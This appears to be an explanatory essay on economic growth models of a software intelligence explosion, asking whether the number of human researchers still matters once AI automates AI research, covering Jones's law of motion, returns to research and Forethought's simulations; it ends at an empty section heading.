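# Human researchers in models of a software intelligence explosion: starting condition or continuing input?

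## How growth models link researchers to software progress

AI companies employ researchers to improve AI systems, and the systems now do a growing part of that research. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI already writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. If AI systems come to do the rest of the research too, it is unclear whether the number of people a laboratory employs will still matter. Most models of very fast AI progress use an older theory from economics about how the number of researchers drives technical progress.

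In those models, software means everything that improves AI other than more computing power: algorithms, data, training methods, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts around a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a software intelligence explosion as a period of rapid progress in which AI improves AI software without needing more hardware. In the paper's diagram of this loop, AI systems replace the human researchers. Whether that removes people from the process permanently depends on the equation behind the diagram.

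### The law of motion

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to a family of models in which a fixed number of researchers keeps an economy growing at a fixed rate, so that twice as many researchers would make it grow twice as fast. Industrial economies had not behaved that way. They had added researchers for decades and their growth had not sped up. With software in place of the economy's whole stock of ideas, Jones's amended equation reads:

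growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

Proofreading a long manuscript is a fair everyday comparison.

- S is the level of software, measured as a multiplier on what a given amount of computing power can do. For the proofreaders it is how clean the text has become.
- R is research input: the proofreaders at work today, with whatever equipment they need.
- λ (lambda) stands for diminishing returns to working in parallel. Two people reading the same page catch many of the same errors. With λ = 0.5, doubling R speeds up progress by 2^0.5, or about 41%; with λ = 1 it would double the pace.
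- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. The glaring errors go first, and the cleaner the text, the longer the search for the next one. With β = 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given R can deliver.
- a is a constant for overall speed, like how fast an average proofreader reads.

Research takes more than thinking, though. People who work on AI test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, so the models usually split research input in two:

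R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L is cognitive labour, the thinking that goes into research, whether people or machines supply it. C is experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. The exponent α (alpha) is the weight of labour relative to compute. If α = 0.5, doubling L alone raises R by 41%, and doubling both inputs doubles R. The effect of labour on the pace of progress depends on both exponents, λ and α, and their product is written p. Doubling parallel labour multiplies the pace by 2^p.

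As long as people do all the research, L equals the number of human researchers, H. This number covers the whole field, because any number of people can use an idea at once. As Jones (2021) remarks in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Luxembourg's growth does not come only from ideas invented in Luxembourg. Similarly, a laboratory that stopped hiring would still benefit from what others discover, to the extent that their results become known to it.

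Notation varies between sources. Jones writes A for the stock of ideas, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which applies the same law to AI, uses α for the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Here, each letter keeps the meaning given above.

### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

Everything that follows depends on β being greater than zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by comparing how fast technologies improved with how much research went into them. In their best-known case, computer chips, density doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the United States as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth stayed level or declined,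 according to the working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). They found much the same pattern in crops, medicine and company accounts, with occasional exceptions such as one of two measures for cotton.

The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, or r, combines both kinds of diminishing returns. When research input grows steadily, software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and colleagues estimate r at about 0.32 for the US economy, and that its own replication gives 0.25. At 0.32, research input has to grow almost ninefold (2 to the power 1/0.32) each time technology doubles, just to keep the growth rate constant. For chips, Jones puts β at about 0.2, so r is 5 if λ = 1, and research input has to grow only 15% per doubling. Estimates for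 software lie between these two values, some below 1 and some above.

The study has two limitations as evidence about headcount. First, it measures research input as R&D spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, and the OECD points out that this is not a count of scientists, since some of the money buys equipment and materials. Second, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that both numbers could be very low. In the extreme case, extra researchers add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to be run one after another, and this alone would explain why growth stayed steady while the research workforce grew. A laboratory could then add thousands of people or AI systems with little effect on its pace. Most of the literature on software instead assumes that extra researchers help and that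 ideas get harder to find.

### Growth in headcount, and its level

Suppose software grows at a constant percentage rate, g. Economists call such a path balanced growth. For the right-hand side of the law of motion to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as S^β, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times g. Research input in turn grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of its two parts. Writing n for the growth rate of human headcount and g_C for that of experiment compute:

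g = (λ/β) · [α·n + (1−α)·g_C]

Take r = 1 and α = 0.5, with headcount growing 20% a year and compute 50%. Software then grows 35% a year. If the field stops adding people but goes on adding chips, the rate drifts down to 25%. (These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.)

The formula does not include H itself, so a field of 10,000 researchers and a field of 1,000 settle at the same growth rate if both expand at the same speed. On a balanced path, S is proportional to H raised to the power α·r. With the numbers above and equal compute, a field with ten times as many researchers therefore has about 3.2 times as much software at every date. Growth theorists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. Models of this type are called semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but steady growth needs research input that keeps increasing, and that increase comes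 from outside the model.

A one-time increase in the number of researchers therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily. Doubling headcount overnight multiplies the growth rate by 2^p, but the rate then falls back as ideas get harder to find. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2% with a long-run rate of 1% needs 14 years to close half the gap if β = 3, and about 200 years if β = 0.2. The effect fades sooner in software because software progress is faster. With β = 1 and a long-run rate of 35%, the same formula implies that a jump to 70% loses half its excess in a little over a year.

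Level effects can be large. US income per person grew 2% a year after 1950, and Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in the model. More than 80% came from longer schooling, a rising share of people in research and other changes that must eventually level off. A laboratory that plans a few years ahead has good reason to care about a permanent lead, even one that doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

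What if headcount and compute both freeze? The law of motion can be solved exactly for this case:

S = S₀ · (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

S₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate on the day of the freeze, and t is the time since. With β = 1, the field adds the same absolute amount of software every year, so the growth rate falls but never reaches zero. If the first doubling takes one year, the next takes two, then four, then eight. Jones shows that if researchers are the only input and their number instead falls by a constant percentage each year, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling.

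The result that progress never stops when inputs are frozen is partly an artefact of the mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that a power law has no built-in scale, so diminishing returns alone cannot stop S from rising. Correcting a manuscript does have a limit, because the errors eventually run out. The equation does not establish whether AI software has a similar limit, or how far off it is.

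### When AI supplies the labour

Jones considers whether better researchers could take the place of more researchers, and largely rejects the idea for humans because education raises the level of their productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Twenty years of schooling might make a researcher twice as productive as someone without any, but the next generation also gets about twenty years, so its productivity does not double again.

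AI systems escape that argument. Better software makes them cheaper to run, so the same chips support more of them, and a larger S means a larger L. The simplest assumption, which Epoch AI spells out, is that labour rises in proportion to software: L = k·S, where k reflects a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. Human headcount has now left the equation. Leave experiment compute aside for a moment (α = 1), and the law of motion becomes:

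growth rate of S = a · k^λ · S^(λ−β)

Better software now has two opposing effects on the growth rate. It enlarges the workforce, which raises the rate, and it uses up the easier ideas, which lowers it. The exponents λ and β set the sizes of these two effects. Each improvement speeds up growth if λ exceeds β (r above 1) and slows it if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the effects cancel and software grows at a constant rate with no growth in people or chips.

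Growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below, but close to that threshold the change is gradual. Suppose λ = 0.6 and the first doubling of software after the handover takes 12 months. With β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2, the next doublings take 11.2, 10.4 and 9.7 months. The intervals keep shrinking by the same proportion, so infinitely many of them fit into about 15 years. This growth is hyperbolic, and since no real quantity becomes infinite, the model must break down before then. With β = 0.75, so that r = 0.8, the doublings after the first take 13.3, 14.8 and 16.4 months.

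Software can still progress steadily when r is below 1, provided that some input keeps growing from outside the loop. If the stock of chips that runs the AI researchers expands at a constant rate, software growth settles at r/(1−r) times that rate, or four times it when r = 0.8. Compute then replaces people as the outside source of growth. Trammell and Korinek do the corresponding calculation for a whole economy in which machines take over research and people still produce the goods. With r at one third, long-run growth rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Population still matters in that economy because people make the output that pays for the machines.

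The need for experiments makes the condition for acceleration stricter. If experiment compute stays fixed, AI can enlarge only the labour part of research input, and the exponent on S becomes αλ − β. Progress then accelerates only if α·r, which equals p/β, exceeds 1. This quantity is r_cog, the returns to cognitive labour alone. A field with r = 1.5 has an r well above 1, but if labour and compute have equal weight, its r_cog is 0.75 and progress slows. Many disputes about whether "r is above 1" are about which of the two numbers someone has measured.

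Units can also mislead. The assumption L = k·S holds only if S measures how efficiently AI systems run. Some of the available data instead measure how efficiently developers can train a system, or how much data it needs, and Epoch AI warns that a value of 1 has no special significance for such measures.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that also covers the stages before full automation. Progress sustains its own acceleration when the return to research, multiplied by the percentage by which research effort rises when AI improves by one per cent, exceeds 1. This product was zero when people did all the research, because better AI added nothing to research effort, and it grows as AI takes on more of the work. Much of the literature leaves out these stages. In the model by Davidson and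 Thomas Houlden, for instance, human researchers affect only the speed at which the loop starts.

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that measuring labour with a single number lets quantity substitute for quality without limit. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI model equal a strong one. Tadepalli separates the tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per chip, and finds that both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. The objection seems right to me for models of labour generally, and it matters most in the years when AI can do some research tasks but not others.

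### How easily one input replaces another

The formula R = L^α · C^(1−α) also makes an assumption about what happens when labour becomes abundant and compute does not. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, at exactly 1. Suppose labour and compute both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then multiplies the labour while compute stays constant.

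| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500.5 |

With an elasticity of 1, more thinking always increases research input, though with diminishing returns. With an elasticity of 0.5, research input can't rise above 2 however much thinking is added, because the laboratory runs short of experiments. In that case the weight on labour, which the formula treats as a constant, in effect shrinks towards zero as labour grows. This lowers r_cog, so even if it starts above the threshold for acceleration, it eventually falls below it.

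The same arithmetic applies to research tasks, with the work that only people can do taking the place of compute. Jones gives an example in which the elasticity between tasks is 1 and the number of machines grows with the economy. If β is two thirds, growth explodes once machines do two thirds of the research tasks, even though people still do the remaining third. If the elasticity is below 1, the amount of the remaining work that people complete sets a ceiling on total research, so adding people still speeds up research when AI does nearly everything else.

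## The view that human researchers only set the starting point

If AI can do every research task, human work no longer limits total research output. Eth and Davidson argue that once AI systems can do everything a remote research employee does, the feedback loop runs with "humans completely cut out of the cycle". People still build the first such system, and their work determines how good it is and how fast progress starts. On this view, the number of people the company employs after that makes no difference.

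### Why people would drop out

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, a company can run an enormous number of copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips behind a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. They estimated that the world has perhaps hundreds of thousands of AI software researchers, most of them far from the frontier. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison for a single developer in 2026. Once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one company's chips could supply the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the frontier companies employ thousands.

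Counting copies can exaggerate the size of this workforce. An early system might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson accept this but argue that running costs fall so quickly that the AI workforce would soon be orders of magnitude larger than the human one.

A huge new workforce speeds up research once. In a toy model of what could happen next, progress consists of writing papers, and AI systems write all of them. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI efficient enough for the same chips to run two systems. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two systems write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four systems write the following 4.5 in just over a month. The intervals keep shrinking, and their total approaches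 eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the intervals grow from 2 months to 3 and then 4.5, and progress slows.

Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If software doubles in the first month after automation and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson guess that the best AI systems were improving at roughly this rate in 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined. If r is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

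### The simulation, step by step

Davidson and Houlden turned this argument into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company deploys ASARA (AI systems for AI R&D automation), which they define as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. The company's cognitive labour therefore rises 900-fold on the first day.

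1. Software follows Jones's law of motion, with an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute.
2. Labour is proportional to software: L = d·S. Software that is twice as good does as much for research as twice as many copies.
3. Experiment compute, C, stays constant.
4. Putting these together leaves one equation in one variable: growth rate of S = K · S^(p−β). K is a constant that reflects the chips and the starting conditions.
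5. Each doubling time therefore follows from the one before it: next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p·(1/r_cog − 1)).

At the median values, p = 0.3 and r_cog = 1.2, the multiplier in the last step is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before.

That rule alone would take software to infinity, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling. Each doubling of software lowers r_cog by the same amount, which they choose so that r_cog reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Acceleration ends well before that, when r_cog falls below 1. If r_cog starts at 1.2, this happens after one sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. They warn that returns could instead worsen much sooner, or stay high until software is close to the limit.

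Human headcount, H, appears in none of the five steps. Toby Ord uses the same relation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with labour equal to compute multiplied by efficiency, and notes that this assumes there is only AI labour. Omitting H makes almost no numerical difference as long as AI can do everything people can. If the company kept its whole staff at work alongside ASARA, they would add one part in 900 to the labour supply and, with p at 0.3, about 0.03% to the pace of progress. After ten more doublings of software, both effects would be about a thousandth as large. This calculation treats an hour of human work and an hour of equally skilled AI work as interchangeable, which is reasonable only if automation is complete.

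### Four uncertain inputs

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn values for four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to cognitive labour, r_cog | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

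The model uses log-uniform distributions for every parameter except the distance to the limits, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. This puts about 58% of the probability for r_cog above 1, where progress speeds up at first. The median of 1.2 comes from data on image recognition and a series of adjustments, several of them guesses.

The distance to the limits is the least certain of the four. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training ASARA takes about 10^28 computing operations and that a human learns with about 10^24, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which they widen to two to six. They then list ways learning could become more efficient than the brain's, such as more data, better teaching material and algorithms free of biological constraints. Multiplying their guesses gives another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, and they cut the upper figure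 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They count each order of magnitude as one year of progress because the effective compute used to develop AI had been growing about tenfold a year. The largest historical efficiency gain they could cite was about two orders of magnitude in three years.

They calculate p by multiplying λ = 0.6 by α = 0.5. They say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ, and the value of α is an assumption about how much software progress comes from thinking rather than experiments.

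### How large is the jump on the first day?

The initial speed-up is the pace of progress just after the handover divided by the pace people had been achieving. One estimate comes from the growth model. Thirty times as many researchers working in parallel will duplicate some of each other's work, so both λ and α apply, and the pace rises by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so only α applies, and the factor is 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times faster. (The paper prints the first exponent as α^λ, but its result of 2.8 requires α times λ.) If extra speed brought the same diminishing returns as extra people, the whole 900-fold increase in labour would raise the pace by a factor of 900^0.3, or 7.7. That is close to the median of 8 that Davidson and Houlden chose, and it is also what their law of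 motion implies if all the labour counts as parallel.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies of every colleague had arrived, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times faster. One researcher thought that ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another thought that 60 years of progress would take three. A third expected a tenfold speed-up for the first three years' worth of progress but only about a threefold one for ten years' worth. Most named the time and compute that experiments take as the main constraint.

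AI 2027, a forecasting scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, provides more estimates. Its researchers asked people in the field how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute, and separately estimated the gains from abundant AI labour, such as smaller and better-chosen experiments.

| Evidence for the initial speed-up | Software progress becomes faster by a factor of |
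|---|---|
| Five researchers, asked for the total | 10 |
| Five researchers, asked about each source of gains | 28 |
| AI 2027, from the effect of having less compute | 21 |
| AI 2027, gains from an AI that only matches top programmers | 5 |
| AI 2027, gains from an AI that matches the best researchers | 417 |
| Growth model | 15 |

The two figures from the five researchers are geometric means. Davidson and Houlden doubled them because they attribute only half of AI progress to software. They also considered how much a company would slow down if it had fewer and slower researchers. This thought experiment suggests a large multiplier but doesn't give a specific number. Their median of 8 is lower than most of the estimates in the table, partly because they expect weaker AI systems to find many of the easier improvements before ASARA arrives.

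None of this evidence comes from watching anyone automate research. The interviews also assumed more compute than the simulation does. The five researchers were to assume that the company's compute kept growing as usual and that the AI copies had extra chips of their own, while the simulation holds compute fixed. Forethought adds that the interviewees came from its authors' professional networks and probably represent people who expect fast progress. Given this evidence, a range as wide as 2 to 32 seems fair.

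### What comes out

The simulation measures progress in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Because only half of that progress came from software, fitting three years of overall progress into one takes six years' worth of software improvement. For scale, Davidson and Houlden note that GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart. The table gives the probability of each outcome in the main model and in two variants.

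| Outcome | Main model | With retraining | With a gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure, which gives about 60% and 20% for the first two outcomes in the main model.

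The retraining variant accounts for the time it takes to train each new generation of AI. As progress speeds up, training has to get shorter, so the company must use some of its efficiency gains to shorten it instead of to build better systems. Doubling the pace of progress takes six doublings of software in this variant, compared with five in the main model, but the probabilities barely change.

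At the median inputs, most of the speed in these results comes from the initial jump at the handover rather than from runaway feedback. Software had been doubling every three months, by Davidson and Houlden's estimate, so a speed-up of 8 cuts the doubling time to 11.4 days on the first day. If their rule is followed from there, with the ceiling 44 doublings away (four for each of the 11 years), the fastest doubling is the ninth, at 9.8 days, and progress then slows. Software doubles 26 times in the first year, which is worth a little over three years of overall progress. It would have doubled 32 times if the pace had stayed at its first-day level. The feedback loop still matters, because the pace would fall much sooner without it. The runs in which acceleration contributes more than the initial jump are those with r_cog well above 1 and a distant ceiling.

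### Where people still enter

People disappear from the equations once the simulation starts, but three of its inputs depend on them.

The recent doubling time of three months measures what human researchers achieved. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shortened this to six months to include improvements made after training. They then shortened it to three because better training also yields more capable systems, which they value more highly than extra copies. The three-month figure describes the whole field, although the scenario concerns one company.

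The returns parameter, r_cog, is also based on human research, specifically on how many times software doubled each time the number of human researchers doubled. Using it for an AI workforce requires assuming that AI labour has the same diminishing returns as human labour.

The definition of ASARA ties the size of the AI workforce to the number of staff it replaces. A company with 1,000 researchers gets 30,000 AI systems, each working 30 times as fast as a human, and a company with 2,000 gets 60,000. Taken literally, this makes hiring before the handover very valuable, since each extra researcher later adds AI labour equal to that of 900 researchers.

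That is a stipulation, though, and in practice the number would depend on the chips. Davidson and Houlden show this when they explain where the number 900 comes from. They suppose that a company can run 10^21 operations a second and that an AI system needs 10^15 operations a second to match a person, the same number they assume the brain uses. The company can then run the equivalent of a million people, or 1,000 for each of its 1,000 researchers, which is roughly 30 times 30. With 2,000 researchers and the same chips, it could still run only a million, or 500 for each person replaced.

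Headcount then cancels out of the pace after the handover:

pace after = pace before × (AI labour ÷ H)^p

The pace before the handover is proportional to H^p, so a larger staff works faster beforehand but gains less speed from being replaced, and the two effects cancel exactly. Two companies with equally good software and the same chips would move at the same speed on the first day of full automation, even if one had ten times as many researchers. The larger staff would probably have got there sooner. Human researchers therefore mainly affect when full automation begins and how good the software is by then, and have much less effect on the speed of progress at that point.

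### What a slower start would change

A simplified calculation shows what "starting point" means in the mathematics. Take the median inputs and remove the ceiling. (This is an illustration of the equations. It is not a forecast, and Davidson and Houlden do not make one like it.) A doubling time of three months is a continuous growth rate of 2.8 per year, and the speed-up of 8 raises that to about 22 per year. Writing g₀ for this starting rate, software reaches infinity after

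t* = 1 / ((p − β) · g₀) = 1 / (0.05 × 22.2) ≈ 0.9 years

Halving the starting rate doubles the wait to 1.8 years, and software goes through the same sequence of levels at half the speed. If r_cog were below 1, doubling the starting rate would not produce an explosion, because progress would still slow down, only from a higher speed. The condition for acceleration, p greater than β, does not include the starting rate or the number of people who produced it.

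With p at 0.3, the workforce would have to be about ten times smaller to halve the starting rate. On a literal reading of the definition of ASARA, cutting the staff from 1,000 to 100 before the handover would therefore delay the explosion by about 11 months. If chips set the size of the AI workforce, the cut would not change the speed after the handover.

The ceiling makes the starting rate more important for what happens within a given year. With a ceiling, halving the initial speed-up from 8 to 4 cuts the median run's first-year doublings from 26 to 17, or from about three years of overall progress to about two. Software still approaches the same ceiling, but a government trying to adapt to the new systems would notice the slower first year.

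The calculation that software reaches infinity in 0.9 years also treats the loop as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a proof that a loop made of discrete steps can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. That would be hard here, because the largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At a doubling time of 11 days, software would double about eight times during a single run, so improvements would have to reach the AI researchers in some other way, such as further training of an existing model or better tools around it. Ord concludes that the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. The calculated date therefore can't be taken literally, although human researchers still don't re-enter the equations.

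The calculation also depends on the elasticity being 1. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if the elasticity is below 1, AI labour alone cannot produce an explosion under normal diminishing returns.

### If the handover is gradual

No company will go from human researchers to a 900-fold AI workforce overnight. AI systems already do part of the work, and by the time they can do all of it, they will have used up some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their main model overstates the explosion for this reason, and they address the problem with the "gradual boost" variant.

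The gradual version of the simulation begins with AI that adds 10% to the normal pace of software progress. Over five years, while the company's compute grows about 4,000-fold, the boost rises steadily to a randomly drawn maximum between 2 and 32. Because this version starts earlier, when fewer improvements have been found, it uses a higher median r_cog (1.7 instead of 1.2) and a longer median distance to the limits (14 years instead of 11). The chance of three years of progress in one year rises from 57% to 59%, and the chance of ten years in one rises from 18% to 32%. The paper attributes the increase to these more favourable inputs, so it is not evidence that a gradual handover is itself more explosive.

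The variant shows that the forecast of three years of progress in one year does not depend on a sudden jump. It is weaker evidence about the role of people in the transition, because it has no human workforce either, only a boost that follows a preset schedule. The update rule printed in the paper also applies the full feedback loop from the first day, so at the median inputs each doubling of software takes 8% less time than the last even before the boost grows. That would be right if labour already rose in proportion to software, but while people still do most of the research, labour rises mainly when companies hire. To estimate the effect of headcount during the transition, a model would need separate terms for human and AI work and a rule for combining them.

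### If people slow the loop down

Davidson and Houlden also assume that there are "no further human bottlenecks on the pace of progress", meaning that nobody pauses the work to understand the new systems, make sure they are safe or assess the legal risk. This assumption is about how companies and governments will behave, so it could fail even if AI can do every research task.

Eth and Davidson propose measures that would give humans influence beyond the starting point. One is a commitment not to let AI speed up software progress beyond some threshold, for example five times the recent pace, unless specific precautions are in place. At the median speed-up of 8, a company would exceed that threshold on the day it deployed ASARA. Another is to require approval from outside the company for the most consequential decisions. They also imagine people reacting as they did to COVID, slowing progress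 when it feels too fast and letting it speed up when it feels too slow. Human decisions would then set the pace long after human research had stopped contributing to it.

Even a small amount of human review would slow progress considerably. Suppose people review the systems for two weeks after each doubling of software, and research waits until they finish. At the median inputs, software then doubles about 15 times in the first year instead of 26. However good the AI becomes, the interval between doublings never falls below two weeks, so growth can't be hyperbolic. More reviewers would help only to the extent that they can divide the work. The limit comes from the time reviewers take, and a company could remove it by dropping the review.

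Dropping human review carries a risk that the simulation leaves out. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, warn that as people become less involved in AI research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Competition would still push companies towards less review, and the simulation describes what happens if they stop reviewing altogether.

Some human work may also remain because AI can't do it, whatever a company decides. Forethought lists maintaining and expanding physical infrastructure and meeting stakeholders among the tasks that might not be automated immediately, even with abundant AI labour. Chan and colleagues count hard-to-automate tasks among the main frictions that could hold back an explosion. They think fast enough automation could overcome this, but point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate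 or how much those tasks would constrain the rest.

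## The view that human researchers matter until the last task is automated

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the transition with separate terms for human and AI work. The colleagues are Anton Korinek and Thomas Houlden, so two of the four economists and forecasters behind this paper also wrote the simulation that has no term for headcount. They measure total cognitive labour as

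L = (AI labour)^f · H^(1−f)

The formula divides research into many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. AI does a fraction f of the tasks, called the automated share, and people do the rest.

If a field has 1,000 researchers and AI systems that could do the work of 100,000, L is 10,000 when AI does half the tasks and about 63,000 when it does 90% of them. (These figures leave out a factor of at most 2 from people concentrating on fewer tasks as AI takes over the others.) Doubling the number of people raises L by 41% in the first case and by 7% in the second. The weight of human work falls steadily as automation advances, but it reaches zero only when f reaches 1.

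Davidson and colleagues remark that higher output leads to more machines but not more people. When AI makes an economy richer, companies can spend part of the gain on chips, which run more AI researchers. The model has no way to turn output into more human researchers, so its feedback loop increases AI labour but not human headcount. One company can use its profits to hire, but mostly by drawing researchers from elsewhere in the field.

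### One field with a fixed stock of chips

A simplified case shows what this difference does to growth. Suppose software research is the only sector and its stock of chips never changes. (This is an illustration of the equations, with no claim to match real growth rates. Because experiment compute is fixed, r here means r_cog.) AI labour then grows as fast as software, at rate g, while headcount grows at rate n. Total labour grows at the weighted average f·g + (1−f)·n, and on a balanced path software grows r times as fast as labour. Solving for g gives

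g = r·(1−f)·n / (1 − r·f)

| Automated share, f | Software growth if r = 1.2 | If r = 1 | If r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2n | n | 0.8n |
| 0.5 | 1.5n | n | 0.67n |
| 0.8 | 6n | n | 0.44n |
| 0.9 | explosive | n | 0.29n |

With r at 1.2 and headcount growing 20% a year, software grows 24% a year without automation, 30% when AI does half the tasks and 120% when it does four fifths. The denominator reaches zero when f, the share of tasks AI does, is 0.83. Beyond that point, growth accelerates even if headcount stays constant.

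Below the threshold, the rate of software improvement is proportional to headcount growth, n. A field that hires twice as fast gets software that improves twice as fast, whether AI does a tenth of the tasks or eight tenths. The threshold itself, f = 1/r, does not depend on n. In their first proposition, Davidson and colleagues prove the general result that growth in the number of researchers determines the growth rate below the threshold but does not affect where the threshold lies.

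The formula takes f as given, so it leaves out one way people could matter. In practice, AI takes over more tasks as software improves, so a larger staff might reach the 83% threshold sooner, though it would not change the threshold.

Exactly at the threshold, headcount still matters. The growth rate is proportional to H^(p·(1−f)), so adding researchers raises it permanently, but the effect is small. With p at 0.3 and f at 0.83, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by about 3.5%, for example from 30% to 31% a year.

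In the column for r = 0.8, more automation leads to slower growth because software grows more slowly than human headcount. AI labour grows only as fast as software, so each automated task moves to the slower-growing workforce. Human headcount is the only input that grows by itself, and automation reduces its weight.

This applies only in the long run, after automation has first raised the level of software. Suppose the field is growing steadily with r = 0.8, p = 0.3 and headcount rising 20% a year, so that software improves 16% a year. AI that could do the work of 100 times the current staff then takes over half the tasks overnight. Total labour rises tenfold and the pace of progress doubles to 32%. Growth takes about 42 years to slip back to 16%, on its way to 13.3%, and by then the field has seven times as much software as it would have had without automation. That lead would take more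 than a century to disappear. Even then, it would disappear only if people could never return to a task AI had taken over. If they could, a field whose AI workforce was falling behind would reassign people to those tasks, and growth would return to 0.8n.

The table's right-hand column therefore matters little for planning, and partial automation is a gain in all three cases. The value of r determines whether that gain is self-sustaining.

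### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Davidson and colleagues model software research as one part of a larger system, which they call an innovation network. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. The model combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

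The one-field formula can be stretched to include the economic loop. Let e be the percentage by which the stock of chips for AI researchers grows when software improves by 1%. The condition for explosive growth becomes

r · f · (1 + e) > 1

A field with r = 0.8 can never meet this condition if e is zero, since f cannot exceed 1. If e is 0.3, the field meets it once AI performs 96% of the tasks. This condition, too, does not include the number of people or its growth rate.

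In the calibration by Davidson and colleagues, automating all of software research and nothing else puts the economy at the threshold between steady and explosive growth. Automating 13% of the work across all sectors is enough to cross it. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

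Hardware probably explains part of why the 13% figure is so low. With Jones's r of 5 for chips, a chip industry on its own would need AI to do only a fifth of its research, and links with other sectors lower that share further.

I would put more weight on how close the system is to the threshold than on the six-year figure, because a small change in r can move the system across the threshold, and estimates of r for software are far from precise. Oddly, the simulation also implies that people would still be doing 95% of the work outside software as growth headed to infinity, which is possible only because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1.

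Davidson and colleagues do consider the case where tasks substitute less easily. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI automates further tasks fast enough. The disagreement is then about how quickly AI can automate the remaining human tasks, rather than how good it is at the tasks it already does.

### When no task can stand in for another

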